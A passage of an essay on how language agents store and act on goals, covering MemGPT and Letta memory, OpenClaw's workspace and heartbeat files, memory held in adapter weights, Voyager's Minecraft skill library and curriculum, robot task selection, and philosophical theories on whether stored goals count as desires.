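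If the model doesn't write down the user's request for reminders, the running summary may still mention it. If the summary drops the request, as compaction sometimes does with objectives, the original message is still in recall storage. The model can then search the history and correctly answer "what did I want you to remind me about?", even if it has never sent a reminder.

Working context is the best of the three places for a standing goal, but a goal stored there still has no effect until something triggers a call to the model.

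### Running again, and running without a user

One of the two mechanisms that keep MemGPT running beyond a single reply is a flag, `request_heartbeat=true`, that the model can attach to a function call. When the flag is present, the scaffold runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and immediately calls the model again. This lets the model search the archive, read the result, search again with a better query and then write to the user. Without the flag, the scaffold waits for the next event.

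The other mechanism is the event, which can be a user's message, a log-in, a finished upload, a memory warning or a timer that fires on a regular schedule. Packer and colleagues include timers so that MemGPT can run "unprompted". With a daily timer and the marathon line in working context, the agent has what it needs to send a reminder, because the timer triggers a call whose prompt contains the request. If the note is in the archive instead, the timer still triggers a call, but nothing in the prompt refers to the marathon.

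The model also needs an explanation of timer events. A copy of a MemGPT-style system prompt on PromptHub, a prompt-sharing site, provides one by describing the model's "brain" as running in short bursts, some in response to users and others at regular intervals. The agent's unprompted activity thus depends on a schedule and an explanation that developers wrote.

The flag lets the model choose when to stop, but some newer tools remove that choice. Addy Osmani, in *Practical Loop Engineering*, describes a `/goal` command for Anthropic's coding agent. The user sets a condition, such as a target score for a web page. Whenever the agent tries to stop, the scaffold has a second model check the condition, and the agent must keep working until it meets the condition or runs out of turns.

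### Editing under instructions

Packer and colleagues describe memory edits and retrieval as "entirely self-directed". They write that MemGPT can modify its main context to reflect its "evolving understanding of its current objectives and responsibilities". This is the paper's closest passage to the origin claim, the idea that a goal's content can arise in the agent's own memory.

The sentence describes an evolving *understanding* of an objective, which is compatible with an objective that never changes. For example, if the user mentions that the marathon is in October, the model may rewrite its note as "remind the user to train until October", which improves the description of a goal that the user supplied. On a stronger reading, the model could replace an objective with another of its own. This is technically possible because the edit function accepts any text, but none of the experiments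 tests it.

Packer and colleagues obtained this self-direction by putting explicit instructions in the read-only part of the prompt, along with a detailed description of each kind of memory and a list of functions. The model chooses each edit, but the instruction to edit its memory, and much of the guidance on what to edit, come from text it can't change. A model trained only to predict text would also be unlikely to produce valid function calls from such instructions. Even GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did much worse than GPT-4 at searching documents through MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to call functions.

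Two tests in the MemGPT paper show how unevenly models follow a fixed instruction to keep going. In the first, the model answered questions by searching a database of Wikipedia articles. It was told in its prompt that the answer was always there and that it should keep searching, but it often stopped before going through all the results. The second test used 140 key-value pairs of long random codes, in which the value in one pair could be the key to another. Here the model was told, in capitals, not to stop until it had verified that the value was not a key.

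With GPT-4, MemGPT followed these chains at every length tested, up to four extra steps. With GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, its accuracy began to fall at two extra steps because the models made too few lookups. The prompt and scaffold were the same, so the difference came from the models. This is evidence against a strong form of the sufficiency claim. As in Liu and Gabriel's comparison, however, the models may have differed in ability as well as disposition.

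### The recall test

The paper's best-known result comes from a test of memory for old conversations. Packer and colleagues used an existing collection of chats in which pairs of people played consistent characters over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For each pair, a language model wrote a sixth-session question that only someone who had taken part in the earlier sessions could answer, such as where the two had lunch after surfing. Another model checked whether each answer agreed with the correct one.

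| Model | Accuracy with a summary only | Accuracy with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These are large gains, but the comparison favours MemGPT. The models without it had only a summary of the five sessions, which had lost much of the detail, while MemGPT could search the complete transcript. At 50 tokens per message, that transcript comes to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted into GPT-4's window and taken up a small fraction of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000. A third condition with the full transcript in the prompt would have shown whether MemGPT's searches do better than reading everything.

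The prompts also differed. The models without MemGPT were told to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, while MemGPT was told to give its best guess. The judge was told to be generous. The difference in prompts probably accounts for only a small part of a 60-point gap, since the questions asked for specific details that are hard to guess, but it may help explain why plain GPT-4 scored below plain GPT-3.5 Turbo.

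The test corresponds to the third path for the marathon request. The scaffold saves the transcript automatically and the question supplies the topic to search for, so an agent could score well without having written any notes. The test measures whether the model can find a fact when asked, but not whether it would have stored the right things on its own or would pursue an objective over days when nobody mentions it.

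A smaller experiment comes somewhat closer to unprompted behaviour. Packer and colleagues had MemGPT write the opening message of a new session and measured how closely it matched known facts about the user's persona. With GPT-4, the openers scored 0.868 for similarity to the closest fact, against 0.800 for human-written openers. They found that storing information in working context was key to writing such openers. An agent with the marathon in its working context might therefore open by asking how the training is going. However, openers score higher on this measure when they mention personal facts, and MemGPT's were longer and covered more of these facts than the human ones.

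### From MemGPT to Letta

Memory blocks in the agent platform Letta are directly descended from MemGPT's working context. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, a developer can divide the always-visible part of the prompt into several blocks, each with a label, a description, a size limit and text. One block usually describes the agent's persona and another the user. By default, the agent can rewrite a block, but the developer can make it read-only, for instance if it contains company policies. If a block contains the agent's objective, this setting determines whether the agent can rewrite it.

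A block's description strongly influences what the agent writes. Letta calls it the main information an agent uses to determine how to read and write the block. The company also suggests that developers add a block labelled `emotional_state` and watch agents start using it, which it presents as emergent behaviour. The agent writes the contents of such a block, but the developer's label already indicates what kind of content belongs there. For the same reason, an agent filling a block labelled `my_goals` would be weak evidence for the origin claim.

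The agent loop has changed more than the memory blocks have. In October 2025 Letta announced a new architecture without the heartbeat flag or the special function for sending messages. In MemGPT the flag was off by default, so the agent stopped unless the model set it. Newer models are trained to call several tools in a row and to recognise when to stop, and Letta found that its agents performed better when the scaffold matched that training. The system prompt could also be simpler. Models now learn in training some of what MemGPT's instructions had to explain in 2023, which makes it harder to attribute an agent's persistence to its stored text. Developers who want timed runs, however, still have to explain them to the agent in the prompt.

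In 2026 Letta began to replace its special memory functions with ordinary file operations. The agent's memory becomes a folder of text files under Git, a program that records every change to them. Letta's *MemFS* describes a layout in which the scaffold loads everything in the `system/` folder into the prompt on every turn. These files include the agent's identity, the user's preferences and important rules, and the agent can edit them. Newer agents have a top-level index with separate files for persona and user, and Letta leaves deeper folders out of the prompt until the agent opens them.

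Letta can now also update an agent's memory outside the conversation, using an optional background process that periodically reviews recent conversations and saves what seems important, with a message explaining each change. The marathon request could enter the agent's memory this way even if the model talking to the user never stored it. The Git history would also help anyone testing the origin claim, because they could find the edit that first introduced an objective and then examine the conversation behind it.

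### Files for character, memory and scheduled work

Other agents use similar arrangements of plain files. MinIO's *How memory works* lists `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md` among the files where coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex keep instructions and memories. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can work with a person's messages, files and calendar, goes further by using separate files for different aspects of the agent. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) treats OpenClaw's persistent workspace as the mark of a new generation of agents.

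According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, `AGENTS.md` contains operating instructions and priorities, `SOUL.md` describes the agent's character and tone, and `USER.md` records the user's preferences and current projects. The scaffold loads all three in every session. `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions, and each day's detailed log has its own file. OpenClaw recommends reading only today's and yesterday's logs at the start of a session, so on Wednesday the agent no longer routinely reads a request it noted only in Monday's log. `MEMORY.md` should load only in the user's private session, so an objective stored there is missing when the agent joins a group chat.

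These are ordinary files in the folder where the agent's file tools operate, so the agent can generally rewrite them. The template for `SOUL.md` encourages this with the sentence "This file is yours to evolve", and OpenClaw adds an instruction to tell the user about any change.

| Stored text | When the model sees it | Can the agent rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|
| MemGPT's system instructions | Every call | No |
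| MemGPT's working context | Every call | Yes, through function calls |
| Letta's memory blocks | Every call | Yes, unless the developer marks them read-only |
| Letta's `system/` files | Every turn | Yes |
| OpenClaw's `AGENTS.md` | Every session | Yes, as an ordinary workspace file |
| OpenClaw's `SOUL.md` | Every session | Yes, and it should tell the user |
| OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` | Private sessions | Yes |
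| OpenClaw's `HEARTBEAT.md` (to mid-2026) | Scheduled runs, and usually ordinary ones | Yes, if the user or the prompt asks for it |

`HEARTBEAT.md` is the file closest to a list of standing goals. By default, OpenClaw calls the model every 30 minutes with a fixed prompt. In January 2026, that prompt told the model to read the file if it existed, "consider outstanding tasks" and check up on its user now and then during the day (OpenClaw, *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, 2026). By July, the default prompt told the model to follow the file strictly and added, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."

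Under the January prompt, a model that found the marathon request in an old conversation could reasonably treat it as outstanding and send a reminder. Under the July prompt, it should ignore the request unless someone has put it on the checklist. The agent can add it if the user asks, or on its own initiative if the developer has included a line allowing this. The July version also allows a separate interval for each task, so "remind the user to train" could run once a day while other checks run every half hour.

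If the checklist file exists but contains only headings or blank lines, OpenClaw skips the model call to save money. If the file is missing, OpenClaw makes the call and the model has to work out what to do. Someone testing whether a goal persists without its text would therefore learn more by deleting the file than by emptying it, because an empty file produces no behaviour.

By November 2026, `HEARTBEAT.md` was no longer on the list of standard workspace files. OpenClaw's documentation refers instead to "standing orders" in workspace files and to "standing intents" in a database outside the workspace.

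Some developers give memory files less authority. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, provides a prompt that invites the agent to save new knowledge to its memory files but instructs it to treat their contents as reference material. If a line in memory conflicts with the user's request, the request takes priority. The same sentence about the marathon could be an order in OpenClaw's checklist and background information in a LangChain agent, because the fixed prompts around it differ.

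### Memory held in weights

All these systems keep memory in text. In *MEMOS*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that could also move stored text into a model's weights. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly compared memory in text with memory in weights. They gave each user a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and trained it after every session so that the model could answer questions about the user with only the question in its prompt.

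The training uses two versions of the same model. The "teacher" keeps its original weights and sees the user's stored memories M, while the "student" has the adapter and sees only the question q. The student writes an answer y, and training adjusts the adapter to reduce

L = E Σᵢ KL( P_teacher(· | q, M, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ P_student(· | q, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

Here KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token i, and E is the average over questions and the student's answers. The student learns to predict each next token as the teacher would with the memories in its context.

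On 1,438 questions about eight simulated users, the adapter answered 59.9 per cent correctly, compared with 47.8 per cent for retrieval from a text store and 51.9 per cent for putting as many of the extracted memories as would fit into the prompt. With a larger model, the adapter beat the extracted memories by only 1.2 points. Its advantage also depended on how recent the facts were. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the adapter scored 32.4 per cent and retrieval 40.1 per cent. Retrieval had overtaken the adapter after about twenty sessions.

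These questions concern facts and preferences, so the results don't show how well weights would store an objective. They do show that the persistence claim depends on the kind of memory an agent has. If training had put the marathon request into an adapter, deleting every file that mentioned it might not stop the reminders.

One result suggests that a model can keep a trained habit even after it loses the facts it was trained on. The adapter's training included examples of declining to answer when the user had never supplied the information. Over 100 sessions, the model's accuracy on such questions rose from 81.7 to 88.1 per cent, while its memory for the facts collapsed. Without those examples, its accuracy on these questions fell to about 1 per cent.

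## How Voyager builds a library of skills under a fixed goal

Smallville and MemGPT mostly store sentences, while Voyager stores programs. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials from a landscape of blocks and make them into tools. The game sets no final objective. Players usually start with wood, use each tool to mine harder materials, and work up to diamond. Voyager did much of this without a person choosing its tasks. It appears to set its own goals, so it is worth tracing each goal to the text it comes from.

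### The loop

Wang and colleagues published the scaffold's main program as pseudocode. Each pass through it handles one task:

1. The scaffold collects the lists of completed and failed tasks, adds the agent's current state, and calls GPT-4 to propose the next task. This component is the *automatic curriculum*.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving the task. The scaffold uses the suggestion and any feedback from the game as a query, and retrieves the five most relevant programs from the skill library.
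3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task, with those five programs in its context.
4. The scaffold runs the program. The game returns the new state, any error messages, and feedback such as "I cannot make an iron chestplate because I need: 7 more iron ingots".
5. A separate GPT-4 call, the critic, receives the task and the new state. It outputs whether the task succeeded and, if it didn't, a suggestion.
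6. After a failure, the scaffold goes back to step 2 with the feedback, the errors and the suggestion. It allows four rounds in all.
7. If a round succeeds, the scaffold stores the program in the library and logs the task as completed. Otherwise it logs the task as failed. Either way, it then asks for a new task.

The library indexes each program by the embedding of a short description that GPT-3.5 writes. In a check of 309 retrievals, the correct program was the top result in 80.2 per cent of cases and among the top five in 96.5 per cent.

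The critic decides which skills enter the library, so its mistakes can put faulty skills there. It judges most tasks from the player's inventory. In one example from its prompt, holding rotten flesh counts as evidence that the player killed a zombie. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave Voyager screenshots so that it could build structures, and they checked the critic's verdicts by hand. The critic accepted 20 of 50 attempted builds, and two of those acceptances were wrong.

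Even a correct verdict applies only to the situation in which the program ran. Wang and colleagues print one skill that crafts planks from logs. If the inventory contains no log, the program mines one but doesn't then check which kind of wood it mined, so the crafting step fails. The program presumably entered the library after a run in which the agent already had a log.

### Where the goal is written

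Wang and colleagues wrote Voyager's overall goal into the fixed prompt for its curriculum. The prompt describes the model as an assistant to a player whose ultimate goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", to complete as many varied tasks as possible, and to become the best Minecraft player in the world. The same goal appears at the start of the prompt that GPT-3.5 uses to generate background questions about the game. The prompts for writing code and judging success include only the current task, not the overall goal.

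The curriculum prompt also contains narrower preferences. The next task should be novel and interesting, within the agent's reach, and not a repeat unless the agent needs more materials. The model must not propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore and not stay in one place. It must also avoid tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, because a text-only model can't check the results. If Voyager keeps exploring after dark, it may be because the designers ruled out taking shelter, though an observer might attribute it to curiosity.

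| Text | Where it comes from | Does the call that proposes tasks receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum prompt, with the overall goal and the preferences | The designers, before the run | Yes |
| Current state | The game | Yes |
| Task log | The scaffold, after each task | Yes |
| Skill library | GPT-4, after each success | No |

The library therefore stores ways to carry out tasks but no goals. Some programs still reflect the specific task they were written for, such as mining ten blocks of deepslate below a certain depth. But a program runs only when new code calls it, and Voyager writes new code only when the curriculum proposes a task.

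No objective below the overall goal lasts long either. The scaffold drops a task after four failed rounds, and although the task stays in the log, the agent returns to it only if the model proposes it again in a later call. Voyager has no schedule like the one that kept Isabella's party in Smallville planned for two days. Its behaviour stays coherent over 160 rounds largely because every proposal starts from the same prompt.

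Much of the rest comes from GPT-4's training. The prompt doesn't include the fact that stone tools come before iron ones, and Wang and colleagues rely on what GPT-4 had learned about Minecraft from the internet. Some of its errors also suggest this reliance. The curriculum occasionally included crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. Nothing in the agent's experience could have suggested that item, but a model trained on text about iron and golden swords might easily produce it.

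### From an empty inventory to an iron pickaxe

The following illustrative sequence is based on the published prompts and a list of tasks that the researchers wrote for a comparison. At the start, the inventory, the library and the log are empty. The curriculum prompt includes a worked example in which an empty inventory leads to the task "Obtain a wood log", so the designers have almost chosen the first task themselves. In Smyth and Suglia's version, the first task is preset.

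GPT-4 writes a program using `mineBlock`, one of several basic functions that the designers provide. Once a log appears in the inventory, the critic accepts the result, and the scaffold stores the program and records the task as completed. The prompt for the next proposal includes the log and the completed task, and GPT-4 suggests crafting planks. A crafting table and a wooden pickaxe follow.

With a wooden pickaxe, the agent can mine cobblestone. An example program first checks whether the agent has one and, if not, calls the stored program that crafts it. The curriculum's next tasks are to craft a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mine iron ore, smelt it and craft an iron pickaxe. The code for each step can call the programs from earlier steps, so later programs can be short. In the actual runs, the agent needed an average of 21 rounds of code-writing to make its first iron tool.

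Suppose someone now erases one of the three texts.

Erasing the skill library would not change the next proposed task, because the call that proposes tasks receives only the state and the log. The task could still be "Mine 1 diamond", but GPT-4 would have to write the program using only the basic functions, which would probably take more rounds.

If the log disappeared, the model could still infer some of the agent's progress from the iron pickaxe in the inventory. It would have no record of which tasks had proved too hard, or of items the agent had found and used up, so it would be more likely to propose the same tasks again. The prompt would probably shrink too, because the scaffold adds information to it as the agent completes tasks, including nearby creatures after five tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and time after fifteen. If the scaffold counts completed tasks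 from the log, the count would return to zero.

Without the curriculum prompt, the model would receive a list of blocks and inventory items but no request. It might write something sensible about Minecraft, but nothing would direct it to propose a task, and the programs in the library would stay unused.

Smyth and Suglia came closest to an experiment on the prompt. They replaced the lines that discouraged construction with encouragement, and the agent began building, completing an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations. They had also switched to a newer model, GPT-4o, and added screenshots, so the change can't be attributed to the prompt alone. They ran the new model and screenshots with nearly the original prompt too, but they measured that version by its pickaxes and the items it gathered, so it is unclear how often it would have proposed to build.

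### What the comparisons measured

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times for 160 iterations, or rounds of code-writing. It collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. They compared Voyager with three general-purpose agent designs adapted to the game. AutoGPT, which breaks a goal into subgoals, averaged about 19 items, so the paper reports that Voyager found 3.3 times as many. ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds written self-criticism, found between two and five.

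All three competitors had almost the same goal as Voyager, also in fixed text, which was to explore the world and get as many items as possible. ReAct still ended one run with only some dirt and a piece of dripstone. A goal in the prompt evidently does little by itself. Voyager's advantage came from the components that turn the goal into a suitable next task and then check the result.

The removal experiments support this. When the researchers replaced the curriculum with random draws from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the number of items the agent obtained fell by 93 per cent, from 63 to roughly four. Each item was obtainable in principle, but many were out of reach when they were drawn. A hand-written list of ten steps towards a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum. Removing the critic cut the count by 73 per cent, because the agent could no longer reliably tell whether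 to move on or try again.

Without the library, the agent kept pace at first and levelled off in the later stages. The figures for tools show the same pattern.

| Level of tool | Voyager | Voyager without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 iterations | 7 iterations |
| Stone | 11 | 9 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond | 102, in one run of three | Never |

With only three runs each, the differences up to iron are well within the variation between runs, and one diamond tool against none is very little evidence. The levelling off is better evidence that the library matters. It also makes sense, since stored programs should help most when tasks have many steps.

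An agent that fails most of its tasks also stores few programs, so the random version lost much of its library along with its curriculum. Because this design can't separate the two losses, the 93 per cent figure doesn't establish that choosing tasks matters far more than storing skills. A fairer comparison would give the random version a full library from the start.

### Old programs, new tasks

The transfer test comes closer to isolating the library's effect. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks they had chosen. For both Voyager and AutoGPT, GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals. Each version had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations. The table shows the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

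| Task | Voyager | Voyager without the library | AutoGPT with the library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) | Failed |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) | Failed |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | Failed | Failed |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) | Failed |

The library reduced Voyager's iterations by between a fifth and a half. It also let AutoGPT succeed four times out of twelve, where it had failed every time before. For this test, the experimenters had replaced the open-ended goal of discovering diverse things with their own tasks. Voyager finished these tasks sooner with the library instead of going off to search for new items, which suggests that the stored programs did not carry the old goal with them.

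The final tasks were new but involved many familiar steps. Making a compass, for example, takes iron, and the agent had already stored programs for mining and smelting it. The programs served roughly their original purpose, but as part of a goal that nobody had in mind when GPT-4 wrote them.

Most of these tasks were also solvable without the library. Voyager succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts without it, while AutoGPT succeeded in only four with it. AutoGPT lacks the critic and counts a subgoal as done if the code runs without an error, which may explain much of that gap.

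### From programs to skill folders

Later systems kept the library and widened what goes into it. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces the idea from Voyager to web and software agents in 2025, and then to shared collections of hundreds or thousands of skills. A skill is now commonly a folder with a `SKILL.md` file, which contains a description and instructions, and sometimes scripts. The scaffold loads the descriptions at startup, and the model opens the full instructions only when it needs them. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), which presents a system that generates these folders by analysing an agent's failures, people still write most of them by hand. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), an agent reviews its records after each task, then adds to an existing skill package or creates a new one. It uses these packages in later tasks, both to explore and to act.

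Agents don't always benefit from skills they wrote themselves. *SoK* (2026), another survey, cites a benchmark on which self-written skills lowered performance by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with no skills, and helped in only one of five configurations. It contrasts this with Voyager, whose programs ran in a game that gave a clear signal of success or failure. Some newer systems require more than one success before adding to their library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ASPIRE, a robotics system that adds a repair to its shared library only after a fresh agent has reproduced it.

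### How a library can affect the choice of task

A skill library that contains no goals might still influence which goals an agent adopts, just as people who can play the piano are more likely to decide to learn a new sonata. In Voyager, a skill can do this only by helping the agent complete a task, which changes the inventory and the log that the next proposal depends on. An agent that can smelt iron will receive proposals involving diamonds sooner. But adding a hundred new programs to the library would not change the proposals until the agent had used one of them.

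More recent systems give the library a direct role. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, built a system that they describe as letting a robot "play" before anyone gives it a task. A model receives a view of the scene, the ten most recent attempts and a summary of the skill library, including how often each skill has worked. It proposes several tasks, and the scaffold ranks them with a formula:

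score = N × 4r(1 − r)

N measures novelty and is highest when the robot has never tried that combination of object and skill. The estimated success rate of the skills that the task needs is r. The second factor equals 1 when r is one half and falls to 0 when success is either certain or impossible, so the formula favours tasks that the robot can partly do. (The full version adds a bonus for retrying some failures and a penalty for repeating others, both zero in the example below.)

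Zhang and colleagues print one such choice in full. The model proposed five tasks, one of which the simulator didn't support. The other four were new, so N was 1 for each and their ranking depended only on their success rates.

| Proposed task | Estimated success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
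| Put the cloth inside the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The tissue box scored highest because of one stored skill for gripping and lifting, which had worked in five of twelve uses. The formula cautiously estimates that skill's success rate at 0.19, to avoid trusting a skill after a few lucky successes. The library had no matching skill for the cloth, so the scaffold assumed a rate of 0.05. If it had assumed 0.05 for lifting too, the tissue box would have scored 0.19 and the robot would have practised with the drawer instead. When the robot practised with the tissue box, it failed to lift it in four attempts, which led the system to draft a new skill for centring its grip.

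In this case, the contents of the library demonstrably changed the agent's next objective. How much the library influenced the five proposals is less clear. Zhang and colleagues can explain the proposals by the skills in the prompt, but they note that this is their interpretation and that the record doesn't show what caused the model's output.

The example also complicates the piano comparison. With a success rate of 0.90, lifting would have scored 0.36, no better than the drawers. Here, gaining a skill makes the agent more likely to choose a task at first, but less likely once the skill is reliable. *SkillHarness* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, goes further in steering agents away from what they already do well. It compares possible goals with the text of the skills in the library and proposes goals that would fill the gaps, because its designers told it to look for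 what is missing. Different rules could push another agent with the same library towards the opposite tasks.

The choice of practice tasks also affects what the agent can do later. On one set of test tasks, using a simple agent, skills from 50 rounds of randomly chosen play raised Zhang and colleagues' robot from 23.2 to 24.7 per cent, while skills from 50 rounds under the formula raised it to 32.3 per cent. As in Voyager's transfer test, the experimenters set the test tasks. They froze the library and switched off the part that proposes goals, and the skills still worked. The skills also helped in a different simulator, where the average success rate rose from 40.3 to 49.1 per cent, although the robot became slightly less successful at handing an object from one arm to the other.

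*PolySkill* (2025) reports that separating what a skill achieves from how it does so on a given site improved the quality of the tasks a web agent proposed when it had no assigned task. This suggests that the organisation of a library can matter as well as its size. Skill folders may also influence which tasks an agent proposes, since their descriptions are in the context from the start and a model choosing its own work might favour whatever they describe. That would depend on how readily models follow stored material. One could test this by giving two copies of an agent the same prompt, state and log but different libraries, and comparing the first hundred tasks each one proposes.

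## The case that stored goals are the agent's desires

When Isabella spends two days inviting guests and decorating the café, it is natural to say that she wants to give a party. Park and colleagues use such language as shorthand, but the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that it can be literally true. Their claim about desires is a step in a larger argument that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. They call these systems "language agents" and treat the Smallville characters as the standard case.

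They argue that most of the leading theories of desire imply that a language agent's stored goals are its desires, without defending any one theory. Their case rests mainly on dispositionalism, interpretationism and representationalism, in versions that don't require an agent to feel anything. One can apply all three to one item in Isabella's store, the plan for her Valentine's Day party.

### What the theories make of the party plan

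For a dispositionalist, a desire is a readiness to act in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella's records describe a café with regular customers and a free evening. She invited the customers and decorated the room, which would tend to produce a party if those records were accurate.

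A disposition also covers what she would have done in other circumstances, such as if the café had flooded on the 13th, and one simulation can't show that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also overstate her thoroughness. They write that she met and invited every resident, but Park and colleagues found that only about half the characters had heard of the party. This does little to weaken the dispositionalist case, since someone can want a good party and still invite only the people she happens to meet.

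The four characters who expressed interest in the party but never planned to go are a harder case. They were disposed to talk as if they wanted to attend, but not to go. A dispositionalist would probably credit them with a weak desire at most, even if the invitation was in their stored text throughout, because on this theory storing the right sentence is not enough to have a desire.

Some philosophers add that a desire directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Smallville's characters meet this condition too, though the retrieval formula has no term for goals. The *Survivor* game that Thudium and colleagues built is a better example, because its scaffold favours memories that resemble the character's current goals.

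Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. Isabella's chats with customers, her trip for supplies and her request to Maria make sense together if she wants to give a party. Dennett adds that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, which rules out crediting thermometers with beliefs. Isabella seems to meet this condition. Anyone who has given a party might guess that she would ask Maria to help decorate, but a programmer could not work this out from the retrieval formula.

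An interpretationist ascribes the desire to the whole system, of which the stored text is only one part. The view therefore doesn't imply that a to-do list has desires, even though the list also contains sentences about what to do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a shopping list changes a difficult problem of recall into one of recognition. The shopper still has to recognise the items and buy them. In a language agent, the model and scaffold do the equivalent work.

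The online essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* describes wanting "in the behaviorist sense", for which the evidence is that a system keeps returning to a target when obstacles get in the way. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in again. Voyager shows some of this persistence when it tries again after a failure, though only for four rounds, which is more than a list of goals does but less than the imagined blender.

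A representationalist looks inside the agent. On this view, to desire something is to have a representation of it that plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Jerry Fodor:

1. The states have meanings that one can evaluate. A party takes place at Hobbs Cafe at five on the 14th, or it doesn't.
2. They have causal powers. Park and colleagues never reran the same two days without the planted intention, but it would be astonishing if Isabella had then given the same party.
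3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. People who want to give a party usually invite guests, and so did Isabella.

Fodor thought that people think in an inner "language of thought", which nobody has ever read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents' language of thought is English, so it is not mysterious.

Still, a sentence about a goal may only describe one. If Maria's memory contains "Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party", Maria has a belief about somebody else. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) answers that a representation's role, especially in planning action, makes it a belief or a desire, whatever its content, in both people and language agents. Isabella's stored sentence about the party functions as an aim in her planning, while Maria's gives her a fact to take into account.

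This is a good answer, but it fits some agents better than others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the program gives each sentence its role by specifying how the model processes it. They suggest that a desire would be stored as "You desire that P". Park and colleagues' description of John Lin contains no such wording, and Smallville's scaffold gives goals no special status. Whether a retrieved sentence works as an aim depends largely on whose next action the model is prompted to produce and how it interprets the sentence. A scaffold that stores goals separately fits the theory more closely. Judged by its role, the marathon reminder would be closer to a desire in OpenClaw's checklist and closer to a belief in a LangChain agent's memory.

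Representationalism requires a desire to be a representation with the right role, whether or not the agent wrote it or can edit it. The lack of ends in Voyager's skill library therefore doesn't make Voyager a counterexample. If Voyager wants anything, it wants to discover as many diverse things as possible, and that desire is represented in its fixed curriculum prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe this as a goal that the agent "is given". A given desire can still be a desire, as hunger is in people, but it doesn't support the origin claim.

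### Marionettes, novelists and feelings

These theories may attribute desires to too many things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives her characters complete sets of beliefs and desires, then works out at every stage what each of them would do. On these theories, her characters would seem to have real desires. To avoid this, they propose a further condition, that a system has desires of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without another mind's thoughts about that very behaviour. A marionette fails this condition because, although an observer could interpret its dance as rational, explaining each movement requires the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They think Microsoft fails too, because when it sues Google, the lawyer who files the papers has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

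Isabella passes the test when it is applied to her designers, because Park and colleagues planted the idea of the party but had no thoughts about whether she would ask Maria to help. But if gpt-3.5-turbo has beliefs about what Isabella would do next, it is in the same position as the novelist, and by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own condition she has no desires. Their argument therefore works best if the model is more like a part of the agent's brain (they compare it to the cerebral cortex) than like an author. They do doubt that a model without an agent program around it has desires stable enough to make it an agent. The rival view, that the model is playing a role, starts from the comparison with an author.

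A comment on the essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* says that one can build a system that achieves long-run goals even though none of its core components wants to achieve them. Corporations and language-model agents are examples. An interpretationist can accept this and still ascribe the desire to the whole system.

Other theories of desire give less support to the claim that language agents have desires. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent without conscious experience would have no desires. "Wide" dispositionalists define mental states partly by dispositions to have conscious experiences, as well as by dispositions to behave. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends such a view of belief, would class a non-conscious agent with the right behaviour as a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists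 define mental states by the roles that scientists find they play in human minds, and might deny that language agents have desires because the agents work so differently.

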